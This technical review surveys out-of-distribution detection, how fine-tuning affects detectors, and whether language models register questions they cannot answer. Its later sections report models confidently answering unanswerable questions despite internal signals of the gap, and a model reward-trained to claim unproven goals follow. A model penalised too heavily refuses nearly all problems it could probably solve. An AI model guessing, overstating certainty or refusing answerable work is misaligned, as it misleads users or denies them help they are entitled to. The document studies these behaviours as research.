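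Density also depends on how we represent the input. Suppose we replace each number with the share of in-distribution numbers below it. This is reversible, so it loses no information, but it spreads the in-distribution data evenly between 0 and 1. Every input then has the same density, and a density detector does no better than chance. The ratio of in-distribution to out-of-distribution density is unchanged by this transformation.

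### Flows and diffusion models on images

Results on images can be much worse than in this example. Tack and colleagues list published results for two density models trained on CIFAR-10, Glow and PixelCNN++. Both had an AUROC of 0.083 on house numbers, which means they assigned a higher likelihood to the house number than to the CIFAR-10 image in about 92% of pairs. Correcting for each image's simplicity raised Glow's AUROC on house numbers to 0.950, but the corrected score reached only 0.736 on CIFAR-100.

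Li and colleagues tested whether models that fit the data better are also better detectors. They trained normalizing flows, which are reversible networks that calculate an exact density, on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models with the poorest fit detected badly, but detection eventually got worse as the fit kept improving. They also modelled the representations of a ResNet-50 with one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution per ImageNet class, as the Mahalanobis score does. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the model fitted ImageNet less well but steadily got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

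Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues used the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet-1k as a detection score. The score worked fairly well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model could often reconstruct noised Textures images accurately, although it had never trained on them. Earlier research had found that flows rely on correlations between nearby pixels rather than on what an image depicts, and Li and colleagues conclude that diffusion models do too.

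Measuring *typicality* instead of density also requires choosing features. In a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, nearly all points lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin when $d$ is large. The origin has the highest density, but its distance of 0 is extremely unusual. The average of the coordinates, however, is typically about 0, so by that measure the origin seems ordinary.

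Li and colleagues give a similar example with animals. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds and the other half show cats of 10 equally common breeds. A model that learns these frequencies exactly gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so its density score rates every dog as far more unusual than any cat. Grouping the breeds into dogs and cats would be better for a detector meant to catch other animals, but would make it useless for finding a new breed of dog.

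## What fine-tuning does to a broadly trained model

A developer with a narrow task usually fine-tunes a broadly trained model. That model already has many features the task does not need, and fine-tuning may remove them. Because the original model is still available, researchers can compare how well the model detects out-of-scope inputs before and after fine-tuning.

### Detection before and after fine-tuning

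*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) made this comparison for text, using RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters trained to fill in hidden words. The in-distribution data were 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on 20 topics. One of the out-of-scope sets was RTE, which pairs short passages with statements that may or may not follow from them.

Before fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 0% on RTE. Uppaal and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs in three ways: with cross-entropy alone, with cross-entropy after further training to fill in missing words in the newsgroup posts, and with cross-entropy plus a supervised contrastive loss. The contrastive version had the lowest FPR@95 of the three, at 24.8%.

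The order reversed for new classes from the same domain, where the fine-tuned model did better. When the categories of one news dataset were split into known and new ones, the fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.877 and the untouched model 0.550. The same reversal occurred with DINOv2 on single-domain images.

The table shows results over the course of cross-entropy training on three tasks. Epoch 0 is the model before fine-tuning, when its head has not yet learned the classes. All FPR@95 values use the Mahalanobis distance.

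| Epochs | Newsgroups accuracy | FPR@95, RTE | Film review accuracy | FPR@95, short film reviews | News accuracy | FPR@95, new news classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 50% | 0.4% | 5% | 93.9% |
| 1 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 93.8% | 25.4% | 74.5% | 62.6% |
| 5 | 84.3% | 24.3% | 92.7% | 47.8% | 87.2% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 85.8% | 28.5% | 93.9% | 61.8% | 89.0% | 47.9% |

On the newsgroups, detection worsened most in the first epoch, which also brought most of the gain in accuracy. On the film reviews, the epochs after the first hardly changed accuracy but made detection worse, more than doubling FPR@95.

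In the film review result, however, accepting more of the out-of-scope inputs is not clearly a failure. The task was to label long IMDB reviews as positive or negative, and the inputs treated as out of scope were short reviews from another collection, SST-2. This is a covariate shift, because the short reviews also have correct labels.

The perfect score on RTE may also be partly due to text length and format. Newsgroup posts are often long, while the out-of-scope datasets on which the model scored 0% before fine-tuning contain mostly short texts. It wrongly accepted 1.2% of the IMDB reviews, which are long.

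Uppaal and colleagues attribute the results to how the model arranges its representations. Before fine-tuning, all the newsgroup posts form one tight cluster, with class means only 1.5 degrees apart on average. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class means are 91 degrees apart. Text from another domain used to lie outside the single cluster but now tends to land between the class clusters, where distance scores are less able to separate it. The same change makes new classes from the same domain easier to detect, because they started out inside the single cluster.

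These experiments don't show that fine-tuning erased the difference between newsgroup posts and RTE. By Fano's inequality, the fine-tuned model's FPR@95 of 24.8% implies that it retains at least 0.39 bits of information about whether a text is out of scope, compared with at least 0.83 bits for the model before fine-tuning. The true values could be much closer together, since Uppaal and colleagues trained no probe to separate the two kinds of text. The softmax score's AUROC rose during training, from 0.757 after one epoch to 0.833 after ten, but stayed well below that of the distance scores.

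### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a network with two linear layers. An encoder $B$ turns the input into features, and a head $v$ turns these into a prediction, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$. If $r_i$ is the prediction error on training example $x_i$, a step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the encoder by

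$$\Delta B = 2\eta \sum_i r_i\, v\, x_i^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let $u$ be a direction at right angles to every training input. Then $x_i^\top u = 0$ for every example, so $\Delta B\,u = 0$. Fine-tuning changes the features along directions that occur in the training data and leaves the others as they were. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change *feature distortion*.

The distortion causes mistakes because the head adapts to the changed features. Suppose the correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and the pretrained encoder computes the single feature $x_1 + x_2$. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always zero. If we freeze the encoder and train only the head, the head's weight becomes 2 and the model is right everywhere. If we train both, starting with a head weight of zero and taking very small steps, the encoder ends up computing $1.60x_1 + x_2$ and the head's weight is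 1.25. The prediction is now

$$2x_1 + 1.25x_2$$

This is perfect on the training data but too low for any input with a positive $x_2$. The encoder's response to $x_2$ hasn't changed, but its response to $x_1$ has grown by 60%. So in this model, fine-tuning weakens the unused direction relative to the used one but doesn't erase it. Weight decay, which the analysis leaves out, would shrink the unused direction itself.

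Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error outside the training directions. It holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid it. The limit depends on how far the head starts from its best value, because a poor head produces large errors that change the encoder. They therefore suggest training the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network.

They tested this on ten image datasets in which the classes stay roughly the same but the images change, for example from sketches to photographs. The table gives average accuracies.

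| Method | Ordinary test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Frozen encoder, new head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| New head first, then fine-tune everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear theory describes deep networks only loosely. In the theory, features outside the training directions stay fixed, but on one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the representations of shifted images nearly 90% as far as those of ordinary images. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first, both kinds of representation moved about a twentieth as far.

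These tests also measure accuracy rather than detection. A head that no longer suits the features of a shifted image may give a wrong answer with low confidence, and a detector could use that low confidence. But the finding that a badly initialised head causes much of the change to the encoder is also relevant to detection.

### Larger language models

Later work found much less damage in larger models. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Their *generative* fine-tuning trains the model to write the class name after the input, using its existing word-predicting head instead of an added classification head.

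They also used *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. This method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction,

$$W = W_0 + PQ$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are narrow matrices, so that $PQ$ has low rank. Here the rank was 16. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Out-of-scope inputs | Untouched | Fine-tuned |
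|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Other datasets | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Short film reviews | Other datasets | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Half of the banking requests | The other half | 0.896 | 0.958 |
| Half of the travel requests | The other half | 0.895 | 0.980 |

Fine-tuning improved detection of new kinds of request but barely affected detection of foreign text. In the same comparison, the larger RoBERTa fell from 0.998 to 0.983 on 20 Newsgroups. Scale alone also helped with new requests. Without fine-tuning, the 65-billion-parameter model reached 0.951 on banking and 0.959 on travel.

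Liu and colleagues then replaced LLaMA's word-predicting head with a new classifier and trained it on the short film reviews. All the detectors did worse than after generative fine-tuning, especially those using distance scores. Kumar and colleagues' analysis suggests that this happens because a new classifier starts with random weights and makes large errors, while the existing head already fits the representation. However, the comparison covers only one dataset, and long generative fine-tuning sometimes made the logit scores worse too.

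Frozen models have improved as well. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested 59 combinations of models and tasks without class labels. One of their detectors is a Mahalanobis distance that treats all the training data as a single cluster. The other is a small diffusion model, trained on the frozen representations, that scores each input by comparing the slope and curvature of the learned log-density at that point.

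With CIFAR-100 in scope and CIFAR-10 out of scope, the diffusion detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 on a frozen DINOv3 encoder, close to published results for fine-tuned vision transformers. The two detectors' results differed on weaker models but were nearly the same on the strongest ones, so detectors seem to miss fewer features when a model's representations are better. On a language model with 4 billion parameters, the diffusion detector added only 5.4 milliseconds per input, which is fast enough to run it before the model starts to answer.

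Frozen features don't solve the problem of new classes in general, though. Even the best DINOv3 detector accepted most of the pictures that fit none of ImageNet's classes.

### An experiment with deleted grammar rules

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a model loses what it learned before fine-tuning, which the comparisons so far don't show. They used a small artificial language whose structure they knew completely.

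The language has 24 symbols, and each sequence starts from one of them. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, and further rules replace each of those with another pair. After four rounds there are 16 symbols, which form the text. At each level, every symbol has six possible rules, which act as synonyms. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so one can always work out which rules produced a sequence.

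Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next symbol of such texts. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and continued training on texts that used only the remaining rules. Nothing in the training penalised the deleted rules directly. During fine-tuning, they measured four things:

- **Generation.** They let the model write texts and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The rate was about one half at the start.
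- **Similarity of synonyms.** They took a text, replaced one kept rule with a deleted synonym, and compared the model's representations of the two versions near the end of the text.
- **A linear probe.** They trained a classifier to read a hidden symbol from the representation, using only texts with kept rules, then tested it on texts in which that symbol used a deleted rule.
- **Prediction in context.** They measured how well the model predicted the last symbol when much of the preceding text used deleted rules but the last symbol followed from kept ones.

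For the similarity measure, let $\hat h(x)$ be the representation of the original text, with each of its $d$ entries rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Rx$ be the text with the deleted synonym. Then

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\big]$$

A value near 1 means the model represents the two versions almost identically. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also calculated $q$ after replacing the hidden symbol with a different one.

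### Fast suppression and slow drift

The model soon stopped using the deleted rules. It dropped them first at the lowest level, where a rule determines neighbouring symbols, and last at the highest level. With $k$ rules kept per symbol, the number of steps this took at level $\ell$ grew roughly as $k^{\ell/2}$. Luo and colleagues trace this to the size of the first training update, which is proportional to the change in the next symbol's probabilities and so is smaller at higher levels. Their derivation strictly covers only the lowest level, and they leave open why the formula also works at the other levels.

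Meanwhile, $q$ stayed close to 1. The model no longer generated the deleted rules, but it still represented them like the synonyms that were kept and could still use them to predict what came next. This similarity, the probe's accuracy and the in-context predictions declined only after orders of magnitude more steps.

The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate. Luo and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that makes each weight's update roughly the size of the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they point randomly up and down, the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore

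$$t \propto \frac{1}{\eta} \;\text{ for steady updates,} \qquad t \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2} \;\text{ for random ones}$$

In experiments at three learning rates, suppression followed the first formula and the change in representations followed the second. Cutting the learning rate to a third makes suppression take about three times as many steps and the slower change in representations about nine times as many, which widens the gap between them.

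This result suggests that the slow change comes from accumulated noise rather than steady pressure to remove the deleted rules. To check, Luo and colleagues altered the loss to ignore any symbol to which the model already assigned a very low probability. The model then stopped suppressing the deleted rules further, but the representations changed on the same schedule as before.

Weight decay sped up the slow change. At strength $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$, it substantially shrinks the weights after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 100,000 steps for $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. When weight decay acted sooner than the noise, the probe's accuracy fell over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, as expected from the linear model of Yang and colleagues.

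Luo and colleagues also tried pulling the weights $\theta$ towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$ instead of zero:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

A weak pull delayed the slow change, and a strong pull kept the probe's accuracy near 1 for the whole run. Neither weight decay nor the pull altered the fast suppression, which requires only a small change in the weights.

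### The bilingual test

To see whether the result extends to natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100.

To measure what remained after fine-tuning, researchers compared the model's representation of each sentence with its representation of the same words in random order. When the two are nearly the same, the representation no longer reflects whether the sentence makes sense. For French, this similarity rose sharply only after about 100 training steps. The model also became worse at using a French passage to predict the English sentence that followed it.

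When trained further on both English and French, a model that had been fine-tuned for 100 steps recovered its French almost at once. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, recovery took nearly as long as it took a model that had never seen French to learn it. Models trained on English and Turkish, which share less structure than English and French, behaved similarly.

The slow change came much sooner than in the artificial language. A hundred steps cover about 3.3 million words and word fragments, a thousandth of the original training. Luo and colleagues report the learning-rate test only for the artificial language, so noise may not be the main cause here. They also fine-tuned two public code-writing models to use a single formatting style and found a similar separation only in some cases.

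### Interpreting a text and noticing that it is unusual

The similarity $q$ measures whether the model treats a deleted rule as a synonym of the kept ones, so these results do not show that fine-tuning first preserves and then destroys the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. After fine-tuning, texts with deleted rules are the out-of-scope inputs. When $q$ is near 1, their representations near the end of the text are almost the same as those of in-scope texts, so a distance detector using that position would probably miss them. When $q$ falls, the model has begun to represent the two kinds of text differently, which could make detection easier.

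Whether a fine-tuned model can still notice out-of-scope inputs depends on where the representations of the deleted rules end up. If they move to an empty region, a distance detector will flag them. If they move onto the representation of another symbol, they will look ordinary but have the wrong meaning. $q$ could fall in either case. The probe doesn't settle the question either, because it learned only from kept rules and may fail only because the model now encodes deleted rules differently. A direct test would be to train a classifier at each stage to tell texts with deleted rules from texts without them.

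The bilingual model lost much of its ability to interpret French, but its representation may still clearly distinguish French sentences from English ones because the two languages use largely different words.

The fast suppression could even help detection, because the model now gives deleted rules a very low probability. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use this kind of signal. They compare the probability of a text under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original one:

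$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

In the artificial language, each of a symbol's six rules has a probability of 1/6 before fine-tuning. A kept rule rises to 1/3, which adds 0.7 to the score. If a deleted rule falls to 0.001, it subtracts 5.1. The score separates kept rules from deleted ones as soon as the fast suppression is complete, even while the representations are still nearly identical.

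The ratio also includes a rough density for out-of-scope inputs, which Li and colleagues found missing from density models. The original model provides this density because it learned from a wide range of text. Zhang and colleagues found the ratio effective for foreign text, new classes, spam and question answering.

### Ways to limit the loss

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping. It would have helped considerably with the film reviews, where one epoch was enough for full accuracy. It would have helped much less with the newsgroups, where FPR@95 had already risen from 0% to 22.1% after one epoch. Kumar and colleagues gave early stopping an unrealistic advantage by choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted test images themselves. Even then, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on those images, compared with 67.1% for a frozen encoder. Luo and colleagues' results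 are more favourable to early stopping, particularly with a low learning rate, but they concern the slow loss of interpretation, not the rapid regrouping of representations into classes that seems to explain most of Uppaal and colleagues' result.

Freezing the encoder avoids the loss entirely but lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the model. In Kumar and colleagues' image tests, accuracy on ordinary images was only 2.2 points lower with a frozen encoder than with fine-tuning. With RoBERTa on the newsgroups, a new head on the frozen encoder reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, while fine-tuning reached 86% in ten.

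Frozen features can also carry over to new data better than fine-tuned ones. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compares detectors of AI-written text on generators that were not in the training data. A probe on a frozen model, fitted to about 25 examples per class, scored 0.893, and a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples scored 0.831. But when both methods used the same data, fine-tuning scored higher on four of five architectures.

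Low-rank updates (LoRA) are a compromise between full fine-tuning and freezing the model. Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) compared these approaches in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, using models from GPT-2 to the larger GPT-J. They trained the models on requests to a banking service, held out some types of request, and used an energy score to detect them. With GPT-J, the AUROC was 0.937 after full fine-tuning, between 0.947 and 0.958 with LoRA, and 0.891 with a new head on the frozen model. On a second dataset, which covers many more topics, full fine-tuning and LoRA were nearly equal at about 0.98. LoRA therefore has a small advantage over full fine-tuning, which is clearest when the held-out requests resemble the known ones.

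A low-rank update can still be large, since a single new direction can be very strong. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA often adds such directions to the weight matrices, and that they cause forgetting. Shrinking them restored much of the model's performance on its original training objective and hardly affected its performance on the new task. Models trained with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned models after one task but more after several in a row, because these directions accumulated.

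LoRA can also help detection because it leaves the original weights unchanged. A developer who stores the correction separately can switch it off and recover the original model exactly. The same model can then perform the task with the correction on and reject foreign inputs with it off, as the separate DINOv2 encoder does in domain filtering. This requires a second pass through the network for each input. The fine-tuned representation remains available for detecting new classes, which the original one often detects poorly.

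In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a pull towards the original weights protected the deleted rules, but they did not test its effect on detection. The pull may do little to prevent the damage that Uppaal and colleagues found. The fast changes in behaviour required only small weight changes, and even the strongest pull did not prevent them. If representations can regroup into classes with equally small weight changes, a pull weak enough to let the model learn its task would also allow the regrouping. A penalty on changes to the representation itself, similar to the one in teacher-guided training, would target the problem more directly.

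## Whether language models register questions they cannot answer

An image classifier's training classes define what is in scope, but a large language model has no such list. It has learned from so much public text that hardly any topic is new to it, although almost no long prompt appears word for word in that text. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data either. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* points out that many training collections are secret, and that even the public ones are too large for computing the average representation that some detectors need.

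Researchers therefore use questions they can identify as unanswerable without seeing the training data. Some lack necessary information, such as what dose to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Others are beyond the model's ability, which researchers establish by marking its answers. Neither kind is the same as an out-of-scope input, but a maths problem with one number missing closely resembles an in-domain new class, because it looks ordinary in every general respect yet no definite answer is right. The model should *abstain*, which means saying that it doesn't know or asking for what is missing.

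### Why reward for correct answers encourages guessing

Developers improve language models' reasoning partly through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a problem with a known solution, a program grades them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Normally all the problems are solvable, so training includes no unanswerable ones, just as every image in a tissue dataset shows tissue.

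*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises and maths problems stripped of everything before the final question. It compares two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and less even on maths. When one of them could reason for up to 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments) instead of 512, it solved more problems but became no better at abstaining.

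Both reasoning models had learned by imitating worked solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward. Tülu 3 allows a closer test, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention fell in the last stage, which rewarded correct maths and compliance with checkable instructions.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", although every prompt told the model to reply that way if it didn't know. Training reduced one model's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. The other three ended at 1% or less.

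The reward explains why. If a guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing pays however small $p$ is. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, answering earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

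Too large a penalty causes the opposite failure. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used this kind of reward on a small model that could solve about 70% of a set of grade-school problems. With $\lambda$ at about 3, the model kept answering. With $\lambda$ at about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of new problems, although it could probably have solved many of them almost every time. The penalty seems to have changed how willing the model was to answer in general, rather than teaching it which questions to avoid.

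### What restores abstention

Shi and colleagues repeated their training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which they rewarded only "I don't know". The table compares models trained without and with these problems. The factual questions have no known answer, and the last column gives accuracy on ordinary grade-school maths.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, solvable maths |
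|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model refused reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. The results on factual questions are hard to interpret because all the answerable test questions were maths, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on them.

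Other rewards work too. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that rewarding models for abstaining and for correctly explaining what is missing improved both behaviours, along with accuracy on answerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify missing information, but then kept reasoning. Penalising reasoning past that point improved abstention performance by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter.

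Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often without training them, by adding a system prompt that described when not to answer. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't restore a feature the model can no longer compute. The share of abstentions that were appropriate hardly fell, which suggests the models didn't just become more cautious about everything. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

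### Missing information in the representation

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) gave early evidence that models represent whether a question is answerable even when they fail to act on it. Linear probes could distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones that the model had answered anyway. The representations of these wrongly answered questions lay between those of answerable questions and those of questions the model had correctly declined, which suggests that the signal was weaker when the model failed to decline.

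In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable maths problems, using the internal representations of five models as they reasoned. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end. By then the model may already have written that information was missing, so the probes may partly have detected that text.

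Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable. The models often explained this correctly, but the request revealed that the question had no answer. A better test is whether the probe can improve behaviour. When Liu and colleagues used it to decide when to encourage abstention, one 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 61% of unanswerable problems instead of 17%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62% to 61%.

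Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a single direction that indicates unanswerability before the model starts to reply. They gave two models a passage and a question that the passage might or might not answer. At each layer and each of several token positions, they subtracted the average representation of answerable examples from that of unanswerable ones:

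$$v = \bar h_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar h_{\text{answerable}}$$

They then added each $v$ to the model's internal state and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". They scored each new question by projecting its representation onto that direction. Adding a large enough multiple of the direction made the models abstain in 96% of cases, so the direction influences the answer as well as predicting answerability.

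The direction caught 84% of unanswerable questions with Llama-3-8B and 82% with Gemma-3-12B on the dataset used to find it, compared with 87% and 86% for an ordinary trained probe. On other datasets, the probe's detection rate fell by 30% on average and the direction's by 7%. Answerable and unanswerable questions usually stayed separate along the direction, but the best threshold for telling them apart changed. Some apparent failures to generalise are therefore threshold errors, which a few labelled examples from the new dataset could correct.

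These datasets all concern information missing from a passage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the signal carries over to other kinds of unanswerable question, using six recent open models. Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing information had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 on another. When probes were transferred between two passage-based datasets, AUROC was 0.77 to 0.90. When they were transferred between maths and passages, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.94, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

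Probes trained on questions to which nobody knows the answer performed close to chance on one set of maths problems, at 0.46 to 0.57. But a classifier that only counted words separated the answerable and unanswerable questions in the probes' training set with an AUROC of 0.94, so the probes may have learned the questions' style. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the representation that word counts could predict, transfer to maths improved to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models. They leave open whether models represent these kinds of unanswerability separately.

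Missing information was harder to detect in dialogue. Kamiński and colleagues wrote tasks whose details arrive one message at a time, and tested whether a probe could detect when the model had enough information. Probes trained on single questions, applied at the layers where they had worked best, scored at or below chance on the dialogues for most models. New probes trained on dialogues reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but a classifier using only the words of the user's messages did just as well. Using the new probes to decide whether the model should ask a clarifying question did not reliably improve the final answers. Even perfect knowledge of when to ask would have helped little, because the models made poor use of the clarifications.

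### Predicting failure before the model answers

A question can contain all the necessary information and still be too hard for a model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using its representation just before it began to write. For a small maths model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words of the problem.

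The probes also distinguished difficulty for the model from difficulty for people. They ranked human difficulty well on competition problems that many students had attempted, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but their correlation with the model's own success rate was only 0.40 to 0.64.

The result is weaker for models that reason at length. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how often it solved maths problems by majority vote over five attempts, and how well three classifiers predicted its success.

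| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe | AUROC, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal remains at high effort but becomes harder for a linear probe to extract. The nonlinear probe's result supports this, although its dip at medium effort is hard to explain. When the probes predicted the success rate on competition problems instead, the nonlinear one did much worse than the linear one at high effort, with a correlation of 0.11 against 0.40.

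Training can't have erased the signal here, because the weights are the same at all three effort levels. A more likely explanation is that success at high effort depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet. A lucky idea or an arithmetic slip halfway through the reasoning may not be predictable from the representation of the question. The probe also has fewer failures to learn from when the model solves 92% of the problems.

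### What hidden states add to the output

Even a good probe is of little use if the answer already reveals the error. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore measured the improvement over a strong detector that used no hidden states. This detector combined the text of the prompt and answer with the answer's format, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added a probe's score and calculated

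$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{output + hidden states}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{output}}$$

In one task, the model had to give the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique, and the detector had to notice invented numbers. Hidden states raised AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's fell to 0.039 when the output detector could also use the model's full response.

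The catalogue task left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same numbers could appear in both the training and test data, which let a detector memorise the invented ones. The multiple-choice results are more informative, and there the hidden states improved detection. Using them also takes less computation than the full output detector, which needs several answers to the same question. But the comparison covers one subject and two fairly small models, so the gain could be quite different for other subjects or models.

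*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* applies OOD scores to the same problem. Besides the angle score adapted from NCI, it uses an estimate of how far the representation would have to move before a different token won:

$$D(z,c) = \frac{|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^\top z + b_{\hat c}-b_c|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}$$

Here $\hat c$ is the most likely token, $c$ is an alternative, and $w$ and $b$ are the head's weights and biases. Both scores are averages over all the tokens in an answer.

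The training mean is unavailable, so the angle score instead uses the point where the logits are as close to equal as possible. For the Llama model tested, that point is zero. On commonsense questions, the angle score had an AUROC of 0.661 and the best distance score had 0.692, compared with 0.632 for a standard measure based on token probabilities.

These scores measure confidence modestly better. They no longer compare the input with the training data, so they can't show whether the model registers a question as unfamiliar. A model that gives a wrong token a much higher probability than the others will still look reliable.

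### Probes before and after reward training

When a question lacks information needed to answer it, the evidence best fits the explanation that models have a signal of the gap but don't use it. Probes find this signal in models that go on to answer anyway, and prompts or interventions can make those models use it. The signal may also be weakened on the questions that models fail to recognize as unanswerable. When a question is merely too hard, some of the evidence that the model can't answer it may not exist until the model has begun to reason. None of these results demonstrates that training erased the signal, but most come from models that had already finished training, so they can't show how much of it training removed.

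Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the same probe before and after narrow reward training, an experiment that is otherwise missing, though only in one small setting. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles consisting of facts, rules and a goal, and asked whether the goal followed. They deliberately rewarded the model for claiming that it did, even without a valid proof. In ten training runs, the model almost stopped reporting that a goal did not follow.

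A linear probe fitted before this training still separated the two kinds of puzzle in all ten models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its original threshold misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose goals did not follow. Training had moved these puzzles' representations towards those of the other puzzles without merging the two groups. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a related gap between representation and behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning. In work by Luo and colleagues, deleted grammar rules also disappeared from a model's output long before its representations changed much.

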